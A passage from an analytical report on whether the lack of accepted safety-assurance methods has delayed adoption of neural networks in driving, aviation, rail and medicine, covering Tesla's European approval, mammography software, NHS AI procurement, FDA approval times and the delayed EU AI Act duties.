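RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that the agency carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, and compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas that did not have it. That much driving can reveal common faults, but it is too little to compare death rates, because at the American rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would average about 0.01 deaths over the same distance. Test drivers may also supervise more carefully than customers do. RDW first called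 the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it called the system "at least as safe".

Outsiders cannot check the comparison because Tesla asked regulators to keep the safety file sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026) reports that a Reuters investigation found the evidence weaker than Tesla claims. Emails that Reuters obtained also show Tesla pressing RDW to scale back its review, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). RDW replies that it verified how Tesla collected the data and had its own experts review the statistics.

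About a dozen EU countries have accepted the Dutch approval. A vote on extending it to the whole EU is due on 15 December 2026. The extension needs the support of 15 countries that together have 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister backed it in October. France followed on 4 December (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the national approvals lapse after six months if the vote fails.

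After France and Germany pressed for changes, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, tightened its monitoring of drivers, and cut how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. Above 130 km/h, drivers must now hold the wheel. Most of these changes affect how closely drivers supervise the network, and none provides new evidence of how often the network is wrong.

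### Drivers who stop watching

A Level 2 system is only as safe as this supervision makes it, and better software can make the supervision worse. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, argues that drivers become less attentive as a system appears more capable. Continuing the invented example shows how much this could matter:

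| Software errs once in | Drivers catch | Crash once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 99% of errors | 1 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 99% of errors | 10 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 90% of errors | 1 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 50% of errors | 200,000 miles |

In the third row, a tenfold improvement in the software has made the car no safer.

American investigators have found many crashes involving inattentive drivers. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside about half because the data was insufficient, the other driver was at fault, or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in front of it even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or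 soften the collision. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. By then Tesla had recalled all its cars with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings, and the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

The problem extends beyond Tesla. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two 2024 crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In San Antonio, a driver distracted by the car's screen ran into a stationary Honda at 75 mph. In Philadelphia, a driver who had been drinking, and was probably using a phone, hit a stopped car at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Neither the driver nor the car braked in either crash.

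Ford's cars monitored their drivers, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning, so a driver could look away repeatedly without triggering it. The monitor also could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, concluded that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements".

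### From cockpit warnings to missiles

Daedalean had spent years seeking civil certification for PilotEye when the drone maker Destinus announced in August 2025 that it would buy the company. Destinus completed the purchase that December. ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* gives the price as 180 million Swiss francs, or about $225 million.

Destinus says Daedalean's staff will keep developing AI for civil aviation, including pilot assistance. But it also expects the purchase to speed up its military work, and it lists more military uses than civil ones, in more detail. They include navigation where satellite signals are jammed, target-seeking systems for interceptors and cruise missiles, and coordination of drone swarms. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive, became Destinus's Chief Military Program Officer.

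Much of the technology carries over easily. A camera and a network that help a pilot work out the aircraft's position can do the same for a drone whose satellite receiver has stopped working, but the drone does not need to be as reliable as an airliner. If jamming would otherwise make half of a batch of drones miss, a network that cuts the misses to one in twenty is a large improvement, even though a civil certifier would reject the same network for landing passenger aircraft.

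Neither Daedalean nor Destinus has cited slow certification as a reason for the sale that took Daedalean into defence. Gouverneur said the merger would build on work the two companies were already doing together. Destinus had changed direction too, putting its plans for a hydrogen-powered hypersonic aircraft on hold. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was now working "primarily for the defense sector and other applications".

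Certification delay could still have contributed to the sale. Daedalean employed more than 150 specialists, and its best-known civil product could not go on general sale without approval, which would have given the company more reason to welcome a buyer. But European demand for drones was rising anyway, and Destinus might have made the same offer to a company with a certified product. The sale shows that people and technology can move from civil aviation to defence, but it does not show that the lack of a civil standard caused the move.

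The military use also changes who is in danger. Civil certification exists mainly to protect passengers and people on the ground from accidents, while the people most at risk from a missile's target-seeking system include civilians it might mistake for a target. Many states must review the legality of new weapons under a treaty, but each conducts its own review and need not publish it.

### Off the safety-critical path

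Many companies have kept their networks in the same industry but used them for less critical work. GE Aerospace, for example, supplies a tool that uses AI to select images of turbine blades during engine inspections. A technician uses the images to decide whether a blade is damaged, much as PAPNET's reviewers judged cells.

Similarly, a network that predicts when parts will fail is easier to approve if it adds to existing inspections than if it replaces them. Suppose an airline inspects its pumps every 1,000 hours, and a network that monitors their temperature and vibration spots 80 per cent of failing pumps early. If the airline keeps its inspections, they are as likely as before to catch the 20 per cent the network misses, and a false alarm only takes up some of a mechanic's time. If the airline stops the inspections and relies on the network, those missed pumps may fail in flight. Aviation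 engineers call this change a maintenance credit, and the airline has to justify it to the regulator.

The same principle applies to design tools. Under DO-178C, a developer does not have to qualify a tool if someone fully verifies its output. Engineers may therefore use a language model to write code for an aircraft, provided they trace, review and test that code as they would any other. The model itself is not installed on the aircraft, so nobody has to explain its weights. Using it may save little money, though, because verification makes up much of the cost of critical software.

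These uses are weak evidence of redirection. Airlines would want to predict failures even if regulators approved neural networks for the cockpit, and few companies say publicly that they chose maintenance because they could not certify something else. The Collins altitude adviser is a clearer example of a developer keeping a network's role small enough for an existing approval process.

### Outside the regulated boundary

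In medicine, the largest movement has been to products that no regulator reviews as medical devices. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Elsevier, *Clinician of the Future*, 48 per cent of clinicians said they had used an AI tool for work, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. The 2025 figure includes specialist tools as well as general chatbots, and many of the uses are administrative.

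American law makes this possible because it defines a medical device largely by its intended use, which regulators infer mainly from what the maker claims. Software intended to diagnose or treat a disease is generally a device, but a chatbot that answers questions on any subject generally isn't, even if millions of people use it to find out what is wrong with them. When OpenAI launched a health version of ChatGPT, which can draw on users' medical records, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

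Wellness products rely on a similar distinction. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. An app can tell its user "your heart rate was high last night, so take it easy", but warning of a possible heart-rhythm disorder would probably make it a medical device, even if both messages came from the same network and sensor.

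Regulators can also move the boundary between medical devices and wellness products. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that its blood pressure feature was an unapproved device because blood pressure is closely tied to diagnosing hypertension. Whoop argued that the feature was for wellness. The following January, the FDA revised its guidance to let wellness products estimate blood pressure under certain conditions, including that makers do not offer the reading for diagnosis or treatment. This gave makers a way to sell these products without running clinical trials or solving the assurance problem.

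People can make poor decisions with a chatbot that answers well when tested alone. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply. Testing the models by themselves would not have revealed this problem. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions.

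The outcome is odd from a safety point of view because the FDA reviewed UpDoc, whose language model has no part in setting the insulin dose, while patients can put the same dosing question to a general chatbot that the agency has never assessed for that purpose. Many of these patients would otherwise use a search engine or get no advice at all, so unregulated use may still do more good than harm, though no one has the data to tell.

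### Who takes the blame, and who learns from the mistakes

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the human operator supervising it may take the blame despite having had little control, and so protect the system and its makers. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect its occupants. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

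The aftermath of Elaine Herzberg's death fits the description. Prosecutors charged the test car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and decided not to charge Uber. The operator was watching a video, but Uber had designed the software that failed to predict Herzberg's path and had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

Investigators do not always blame the operator alone. In both BlueCruise crashes, the safety board named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, but it also listed shortcomings in Ford's systems as contributing factors and made recommendations to Ford and the government. Sometimes, though, the human is at fault. After a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a woman in 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving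 feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

Responsibility and physical risk can also fall on different people. All three people who died in the BlueCruise crashes were in stationary vehicles, and they had neither chosen the system nor agreed to supervise it. The Ford drivers had minor injuries. A patient using a chatbot is both the supervisor and the person at risk, and usually lacks the training to notice a mistake. Human supervision reduces risk when the supervisor has the time and knowledge to catch errors, as a radiologist often does. Otherwise, it shifts responsibility away from the maker without much reducing the danger.

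Defenders of supervised use can reply that it produces the evidence certification lacks. RDW reported that by June 2026, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the supervised system "without any relevant incidents". At the American rates from Kalra and Paddock's study, human drivers would have had about 11 reported injuries and 0.16 deaths over that distance. The record is therefore encouraging about injuries, if "relevant" includes them, but provides almost no evidence about deaths. It also reflects the combined performance of the software and the driver.

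Engineers can learn more about the software alone from drivers' interventions. If drivers had to correct a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 kilometres, 24 million kilometres would contain about 2,400 corrections, enough to measure that rate to within about 4 per cent. Engineers could replay each one in simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. But this method counts only the mistakes that drivers notice, and they notice fewer when they stop watching the road.

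Someone also has to collect and share the evidence. RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In the United States, the NTSB found that the federal database of Level 2 crashes is probably incomplete, because manufacturers do not always learn of a crash and no federal rule requires cars to record what the system was doing. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe federal records with parts blacked out. Chatbot companies hold enormous numbers of medical conversations, but they seldom learn the patient's later diagnosis, which would show whether an answer was right.

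## How much of the delay did missing assurance cause?

PilotEye has waited five years for approval, main-line passenger trains still have drivers, and Mercedes has paused Drive Pilot. Missing assurance played some part in all three cases, but so did the optimism of the young company behind PilotEye, old railway signalling, and Drive Pilot customers' unwillingness to pay much.

Companies' accounts are unreliable evidence of how much each cause contributed to a delay, because a firm with a late product has a reason to blame the regulator. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that delays under the EU's Medical Device Regulation reduce innovation rested largely on such accounts until 2026.

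### Rival explanations

If assurance is the bottleneck, use should rise soon after a regulator accepts a method, and the same technology should already be in use wherever nobody needs approval. The rival explanations predict different things:

| Rival explanation | What we should see if it is right | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is not good enough | It also fails in trials that need no approval | ProRail's shunting system, which misread the points |
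| Nobody will pay | Approved products sell poorly until someone funds them | PAPNET |
| Liability is unclear | Use rises when a law or contract settles who pays for accidents, with no new safety evidence | IDx-DR, whose maker accepts liability, though its effect on sales is unknown |
| Staff or customers resist | Systems stay out of use where opposition is strong, however good the evidence | Driverless taxis in New York |
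| Owners replace equipment slowly | Approved conventional equipment spreads just as slowly | ACAS Xa, which airlines fit as they renew their avionics |

These causes are hard to separate completely. Investors may refuse to pay for training data while no route to approval exists, and the technology is then poor partly because assurance is missing. Liability also depends on approval, since American courts bar many injury claims against makers of high-risk medical devices once the FDA has approved them (Rogers 2023, *Regulating the Innovators*). The most useful cases are therefore products that already had approval and whose adoption then depended on something else.

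### Mammography software

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. The software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, and a radiologist decides whether each one needs further tests. Three years later, radiologists were using it on fewer than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Digital X-ray machines, which make the software easier to use, were spreading in the same years, so the higher payment may not explain all of the increase. But CAD was approved throughout this period, so approval cannot explain why use stayed low until 2002 and then rose sharply.

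The early evidence for CAD came mainly from laboratory studies, in which the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. Researchers later studied its effects in ordinary practice by linking mammography records to cancer registries. Their first study covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, and seven facilities started using CAD during that time. In the second, 271 radiologists read 625,625 digital mammograms between 2003 and 2009, using CAD for about four fifths of them.

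| | First study, before CAD | First study, after CAD | Second study, without CAD | Second study, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that radiologists caught (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of healthy women they correctly cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the first study, radiologists with CAD called back about 30 more healthy women in every 1,000, and biopsies rose by a fifth. They found one more cancer per 20,000 mammograms, a difference that could easily be chance. The rise in sensitivity could also be chance, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. The study also included only seven facilities that used CAD, for an average of 18 months. A follow-up that NEJM Clinician summarised covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which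 used CAD. In that study, specificity fell by only half a percentage point with CAD, and sensitivity did not change. The harm was probably smaller than the first study suggested, but CAD had still not shown a benefit.

The second study's results did not change when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, in case radiologists needed time to learn the software. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 89.6 per cent without it and 83.3 per cent with it. This comparison needs caution, since they may have used CAD on the harder cases. But CAD could plausibly lower sensitivity, because radiologists are more likely to pass over a visible tumour when the software has not marked it. Even if CAD did help to find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks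 to find it. The researchers put the cost of CAD in the United States at more than $400 million a year.

Newer software does better. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, at the same specificity. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI.

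The Swedish researchers enrolled their first patient in April 2021 and published these results in January 2026. If the FDA had required a trial like this in 1998, CAD would have reached patients years later than it did, and its makers could have blamed the delay on missing assurance. Judging by later evidence, American women would have lost little or nothing by waiting.

### Approved software in English hospitals

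In July 2023 the English health service launched a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. Suppliers had to show they met the medical device rules before they could bid. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed 10 of the 12 regional networks taking part. It drew on interviews with 51 people, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

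Officials expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the software in December. The researchers studied three networks most closely, and those signed in March, May and September 2024. The first hospitals started using the software in May 2024. It was in use at 24 trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start.

Buying the software took much of the time. Each network received between four and nine bids, some selection panel members felt they knew too little about AI to tell the bids apart, and losing suppliers disputed the decisions, sometimes through legal challenges. A network could choose a product but had no authority to sign contracts for its trusts. The trusts turned out to have different imaging systems, so engineers often had to repeat the installation at each one. All this needed time from radiologists and IT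 staff who had little to spare, especially in winter. Trusts with a dedicated project manager made better progress.

Some of the delay did concern safety. Every trust ran its own patient safety and data protection approvals, using its own forms, and some of the committees rarely met. At one trust, the clinical safety officer sped up approval of the hazard assessment by joining a project meeting to go through it on the spot. The officer already knew how to judge the assessment and had only needed a meeting to do it. At another trust, the hazard assessment raised a more substantial problem. The trust wanted only trained staff to use the software, but its imaging system did not control access for each person, so the trust decided to keep a training log.

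All these trusts could buy products that had already met the device rules, so the rules cannot explain why some went live a year before others. Ramsay and colleagues found that the causes of delay closely resembled those that slow other health care innovations, although unfamiliarity with AI made people less certain at every step.

A working installation does not guarantee a benefit either. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the LungIMPACT trial, reported results from 93,326 chest X-rays at five English trusts. When AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, the median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Thirteen hours is only about 1 per cent of 46 days, so faster reports alone could not have shortened the time to diagnosis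 by much. Patients still had to wait for a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists.

American insurance records support the same conclusion. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the claims of about 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023. They found separately billed AI software in the claims of 8,272 people, or about one in 1,900. Use grew twentyfold over the period, but three quarters of it was a single service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. The count leaves out software that is built into scanners or paid for by hospitals, so real use is much higher. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* reports that more than 90 per cent of US health systems have AI for imaging, but describes adoption outside imaging as slow. Health systems say that a lack of direct payment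 is one of the main reasons.

### The price of going first

Approval also takes time. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School used 30 years of FDA data on medical devices such as stents and heart valves to compare the first device of each kind with those that followed. The first devices spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in the approval process, which implies roughly 28 months for a first device and 21 for a later one. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

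Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, which is evidence against the explanation that reviewers need longer to understand a new technology. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. From 1998, the FDA put some modified models into a new product category. These models were delayed even though the agency had years of experience with defibrillators.

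The delay seems to have arisen because nobody had settled what an application should contain. Companies were unsure which data to collect, and the FDA was unsure how to weigh the results of different kinds of study. After the agency published guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, an account of a talk by Stern. FDAnews reports reductions of 2.8 months for heart valves and 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents. An agency that writes guidance has usually reviewed a few such devices already, so experience may account for part of the improvement, though the defibrillator case suggests that experience alone is not enough.

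Stern's figures apply only partly to learned systems. They start when a company applies, so they leave out the time it spent deciding whether to apply and the products that companies gave up on. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers in the first place. More importantly, everyone agreed that a new heart valve needs a clinical trial, and the uncertainty was about the details. For a neural network at level A or B, the aviation committee could not agree on any guidance. Seven months is a reasonable estimate of the delay caused by unclear instructions, but a missing method should cause a longer delay, for which there is no comparable figure.

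Rogers studied device types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved out of its highest risk class. After the change, patent filings and applications to the FDA tripled relative to similar devices, while serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly. So approval requirements do keep products off the market. But the FDA relaxed its rules only for established devices, whose risks it had been able to observe for years, and learned systems in critical roles have no such history.

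Assurance can also speed up adoption, since buyers are wary of products they know nothing about. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared European and American rules for medical devices and found signs that the stricter American testing produced valuable information. In another version of the paper, they estimate that without information from regulatory testing, risk would shut down the market.

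### Is the method missing, or is the system unsafe?

*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* describes Stern's distinction between uncertainty about how a device works and uncertainty about what an application should contain. With learned systems, a harder problem is telling whether a developer lacks an acceptable safety argument because nobody knows how to make one or because the system is not safe.

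Suppose companies develop 100 systems and half of them are safe (the numbers are invented). If no accepted method exists, all 100 lack a safety argument, so a missing argument doesn't help distinguish the safe systems from the unsafe ones. If a fairly good method exists, and 45 of the safe systems pass along with 5 of the unsafe ones, then only 5 of the 50 systems without an argument are safe. A missing argument is therefore strong evidence that a system is unsafe at level D, where developers have a workable method, but hardly any evidence at level B.

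In some past cases a system seems to have lacked only the evidence that it was safe, and in others the system itself was flawed. In 2016 Google's test cars had driven far too little to show that they were safer than human drivers. The later injury record suggests that the technology was capable of this and only the evidence was lacking, although the 2016 software may well have been worse. The prototype networks for ACAS Xu did well in simulation, and their developers could reasonably have blamed the lack of a proof on the lack of a method. Bak and Tran then supplied a method and found collisions.

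Testing against a lower requirement can help show whether the system itself or the lack of an assurance method is causing the delay. The developer of the runway camera cannot test it for the 30 million hours that level B would take, but can test it for 3,000 hours, which is enough for level D. If the camera keeps missing trucks in that time, the fault is in the camera, and a new standard would only get it rejected sooner. If it misses none, the developer has good evidence for level D. The lack of a method is then what delays level B, because nobody can find out without one whether the camera is good enough.

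It matters whether a delay came from missing assurance or from an unsafe system, because the remedies differ. A regulator that lacks a method for judging safety can pay for research, write guidance, or permit limited use that generates evidence. These steps don't make an unsafe system safe, though a clear target helps its developers see what to fix. An unsafe system has to be improved or kept out, and delaying it spares the people it would have hurt.

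CAD fits neither description. Its makers argued that the software could mark cancers, and the FDA accepted this, but the argument didn't show that radiologists using the software would find more cancers, which is what patients needed. Much of today's medical AI is in a similar position, since Lunde found only three cleared devices with studies of outcomes that matter to patients.

### Four industries compared

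The statistics on approval times come from medicine, which has enough approvals for statistical analysis. Judgements about the other industries have to be based on a handful of cases.

The evidence that missing assurance delayed adoption is strongest in avionics. Unlike PilotEye, Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser fitted existing procedures. Daedalean's camera technology is moving into drones that need no civil certificate. However, AI is reportedly also absent from seat-back entertainment, which counts against this explanation because those systems are not safety-critical.

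On the railways, the question applies only to obstacle detection on open lines, since driverless metros were introduced without it. The lack of a target and an approval route for this technology is evidence that missing assurance contributed to the delay, but poor results in some trials and old signalling suggest other causes.

Driverless cars are a useful test case because Arizona and Texas let companies launch more or less when they felt ready. Launches still took years, most likely because the cars could not yet drive well enough. But a company can also delay a launch because it lacks assurance that no regulator has asked for, as Aurora did in Texas.

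In the table, "most" means that the bulk of the delay would probably have disappeared if an accepted method had existed from the start.

| Industry | Share of the delay that missing assurance explains | Main rival cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics: networks in safety-related functions | Most | Ordinary project delays and weak demand | Medium |
| Rail: obstacle detection on open lines | Some | Detection that is not yet good enough | Low |
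| Medical devices: narrow imaging tools | Little | Payment, and hospitals' capacity to install them | High |
| Medical devices: generative and autonomous systems | Some | Too little testing with real patients | Low |
| Driving: United States | Little | Technology that took longer than expected | Medium |
| Driving: Europe | Some | Leading developers and investment were elsewhere | Low |

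## Does the need for assurance slow AI in general?

A lack of assurance has probably kept neural networks out of airliner cockpits for years. Over the same period, more than a billion people started using general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which companies could launch without regulatory approval.

The need for assurance could slow improvements in what models can do, the release of products, or their adoption, and it can slow one without slowing the others. If a regulator refuses to approve the runway camera, no airline can use it, but the network inside still detects trucks as well as before. The need for assurance slows capabilities only if it affects research itself. Developers might delay their own training runs until they have better evidence of safety. They might also have less money and data for the next model if they aren't allowed to sell their products.

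### Why high stakes might slow diffusion

In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change most of the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, making products and diffusion, each of which has its own pace. Narayanan gives an example in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. A language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and people might only later change their habits so much that everyone has custom software.

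They expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, partly for safety reasons. A good test score does not show that a product works in practice, and some failures appear only in use. According to the magazine Prospect, their examples include hospital software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the many unusual situations that delayed driverless cars. One widely used sepsis tool missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it on patients in Michigan. If people can learn about such failures only through careful use, they cannot speed up that learning much without hurting someone.

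The history of medical AI fits Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that AI spreads slowly better than it fits this reason for it. Imaging software spread slowly in English hospitals even after it had met the safety rules, mainly because buying and installing it took so long. This is consistent with their argument, since they also expect organisations to change slowly, but it means slow diffusion alone is not evidence of an assurance problem.

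In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens objects that AI is not continuous with earlier technologies just because its effects are gradual at first. This is a fair point about where AI is heading, but it does not affect the narrower claim that people adopt a technology more slowly when its mistakes can kill.

The billion users are harder to reconcile with the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in 2025 that many people had tried generative AI but few used it much. They cited a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used it, though it took up 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about safety did not concern low-stakes tasks such as help with emails, which make up most everyday use.

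But some of this use is high-stakes, such as the health questions people ask ChatGPT. Approval requirements cannot slow a risky use when an unregulated product can do the same job. They are much more effective in aviation, because a pilot cannot use a chatbot in place of a certified landing system.

### What adoption surveys count

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent the year before. The share was more than 60 per cent in information and communication but only about 10 per cent in construction. Builders don't need anyone's permission to use AI for estimates and invoices, so a need for assurance cannot explain most of that gap.

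The results also depend heavily on what firms are asked. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, and in late 2025 about 10 per cent said yes. When it changed the question to cover any business function, the share rose to around 17 per cent.

Both surveys count firms rather than uses, so an airline that uses AI to write advertisements counts as an adopter even if it has no AI in its cockpits. Adoption can therefore rise without any change in the uses that need certification.

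Surveys of why firms don't use AI have similar limits. American firms without AI most often told the Census Bureau that it did not apply to their business. Eurostat asks firms that considered AI and decided against it what stopped them, and they most often cite a lack of expertise. Many also mention unclear legal consequences or data protection. A company that could not produce a convincing safety case might choose "unclear legal consequences", but so might one that was worried about copyright. These surveys are good evidence that most firms have obstacles other than assurance, but we can learn little from them about the few industries where assurance matters most.

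### Can a brake on use reach capabilities?

Money is the most obvious link between the use of AI and research on it, and driverless cars show that this link can matter. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, their joint driverless-car company, and it closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off, and moved its effort to driver assistance. Investment in the field fell sharply that year. It returned once driverless taxis were visibly working, and Waymo raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in early 2026.

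So developers who cannot bring a product to market may lose the money for research. It is much less clear that missing assurance kept these products off the market, since the cars mostly weren't good enough yet, even in states with few rules. Rising interest rates in 2022 also hurt technology companies unrelated to cars.

Language model companies are less exposed, since most of their revenue comes from uses that need no approval. A ban on neural networks in cockpits would hardly affect OpenAI. Slowing general-purpose products would affect these companies more. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of low funding.

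There is a little evidence on how investors react to a short delay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 and announced at the end of that month that it had delayed its next training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. The announcement clearly did not frighten investors, but the shares may have risen for other reasons, and one morning's trading cannot show how investors would react to a pause of several years.

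In the short run, keeping products off the market could speed up research, because serving customers and training models use the same computers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an illustrative company that uses 64 per cent of its computing for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers. If it could not sell anything and moved that 19 per cent to research, research would have 83 per cent, or about 30 per cent more computing than before. The company could keep this up only while investors covered its costs. Larsen and Dean want companies to move computing away from capabilities research instead. They estimate that capping it at 15 per cent of computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

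Restricting where AI is used could also slow its development by reducing the data that developers get from use. This data matters a great deal for machines that have to perceive the physical world. ProRail had one locomotive to collect images for its shunting system, and a railway with a hundred would collect images of rare junctions much sooner. Developers of language models, however, started with text that was already on the internet, and they can generate many further training tasks themselves. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company trains on only 2 per cent of its work for customers. The figure is invented, but if it is close to the real one, the company would lose little training data from a ban on some uses.

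The need for assurance can also change what researchers work on. Engineers who needed to certify collision avoidance turned to exact tables and decision diagrams, and Kurd and Kelly restricted their networks so that people could read them as rules. Neither choice slowed progress on neural networks in general, because other researchers were improving them on photographs and text from the internet, where mistakes had no serious consequences and no regulator was involved. Developers in a tightly regulated field can later buy or adapt the result, so the field's caution has little effect on the state of the art.

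The clearest way safety work holds back capabilities is by using computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If this means that every monitored job needs a fifth more computing, the same budget covers about 17 per cent fewer jobs.

### The rules that waited for their standards

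In aviation, a missing standard delays the product. In the European Union, missing standards helped to delay the law.

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. It bans some uses of AI and places the strictest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. As with airliners, the law sets the required results and leaves most of the detail to standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply.

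The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write these standards, and they missed their 2025 deadline. Companies would have had to meet the duties without an accepted way of showing that they did. In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed to start the duties only when standards or other guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The European Parliament and the member states removed that condition and settled on fixed dates:

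| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

If the standards are late again, the duties will take effect without them. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, so the delay also increases the number of systems that never have to comply.

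The standards were not the only reason. Companies had lobbied for relief, some governments had not yet appointed the authorities who would enforce the Act, and the Commission wanted to cut the cost of regulation. In aviation, Avidyne could not sell PilotEye while regulators worked out what would count as proof, but the makers of hiring software could keep selling their products while the standards committees worked.

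### Holds inside the AI companies

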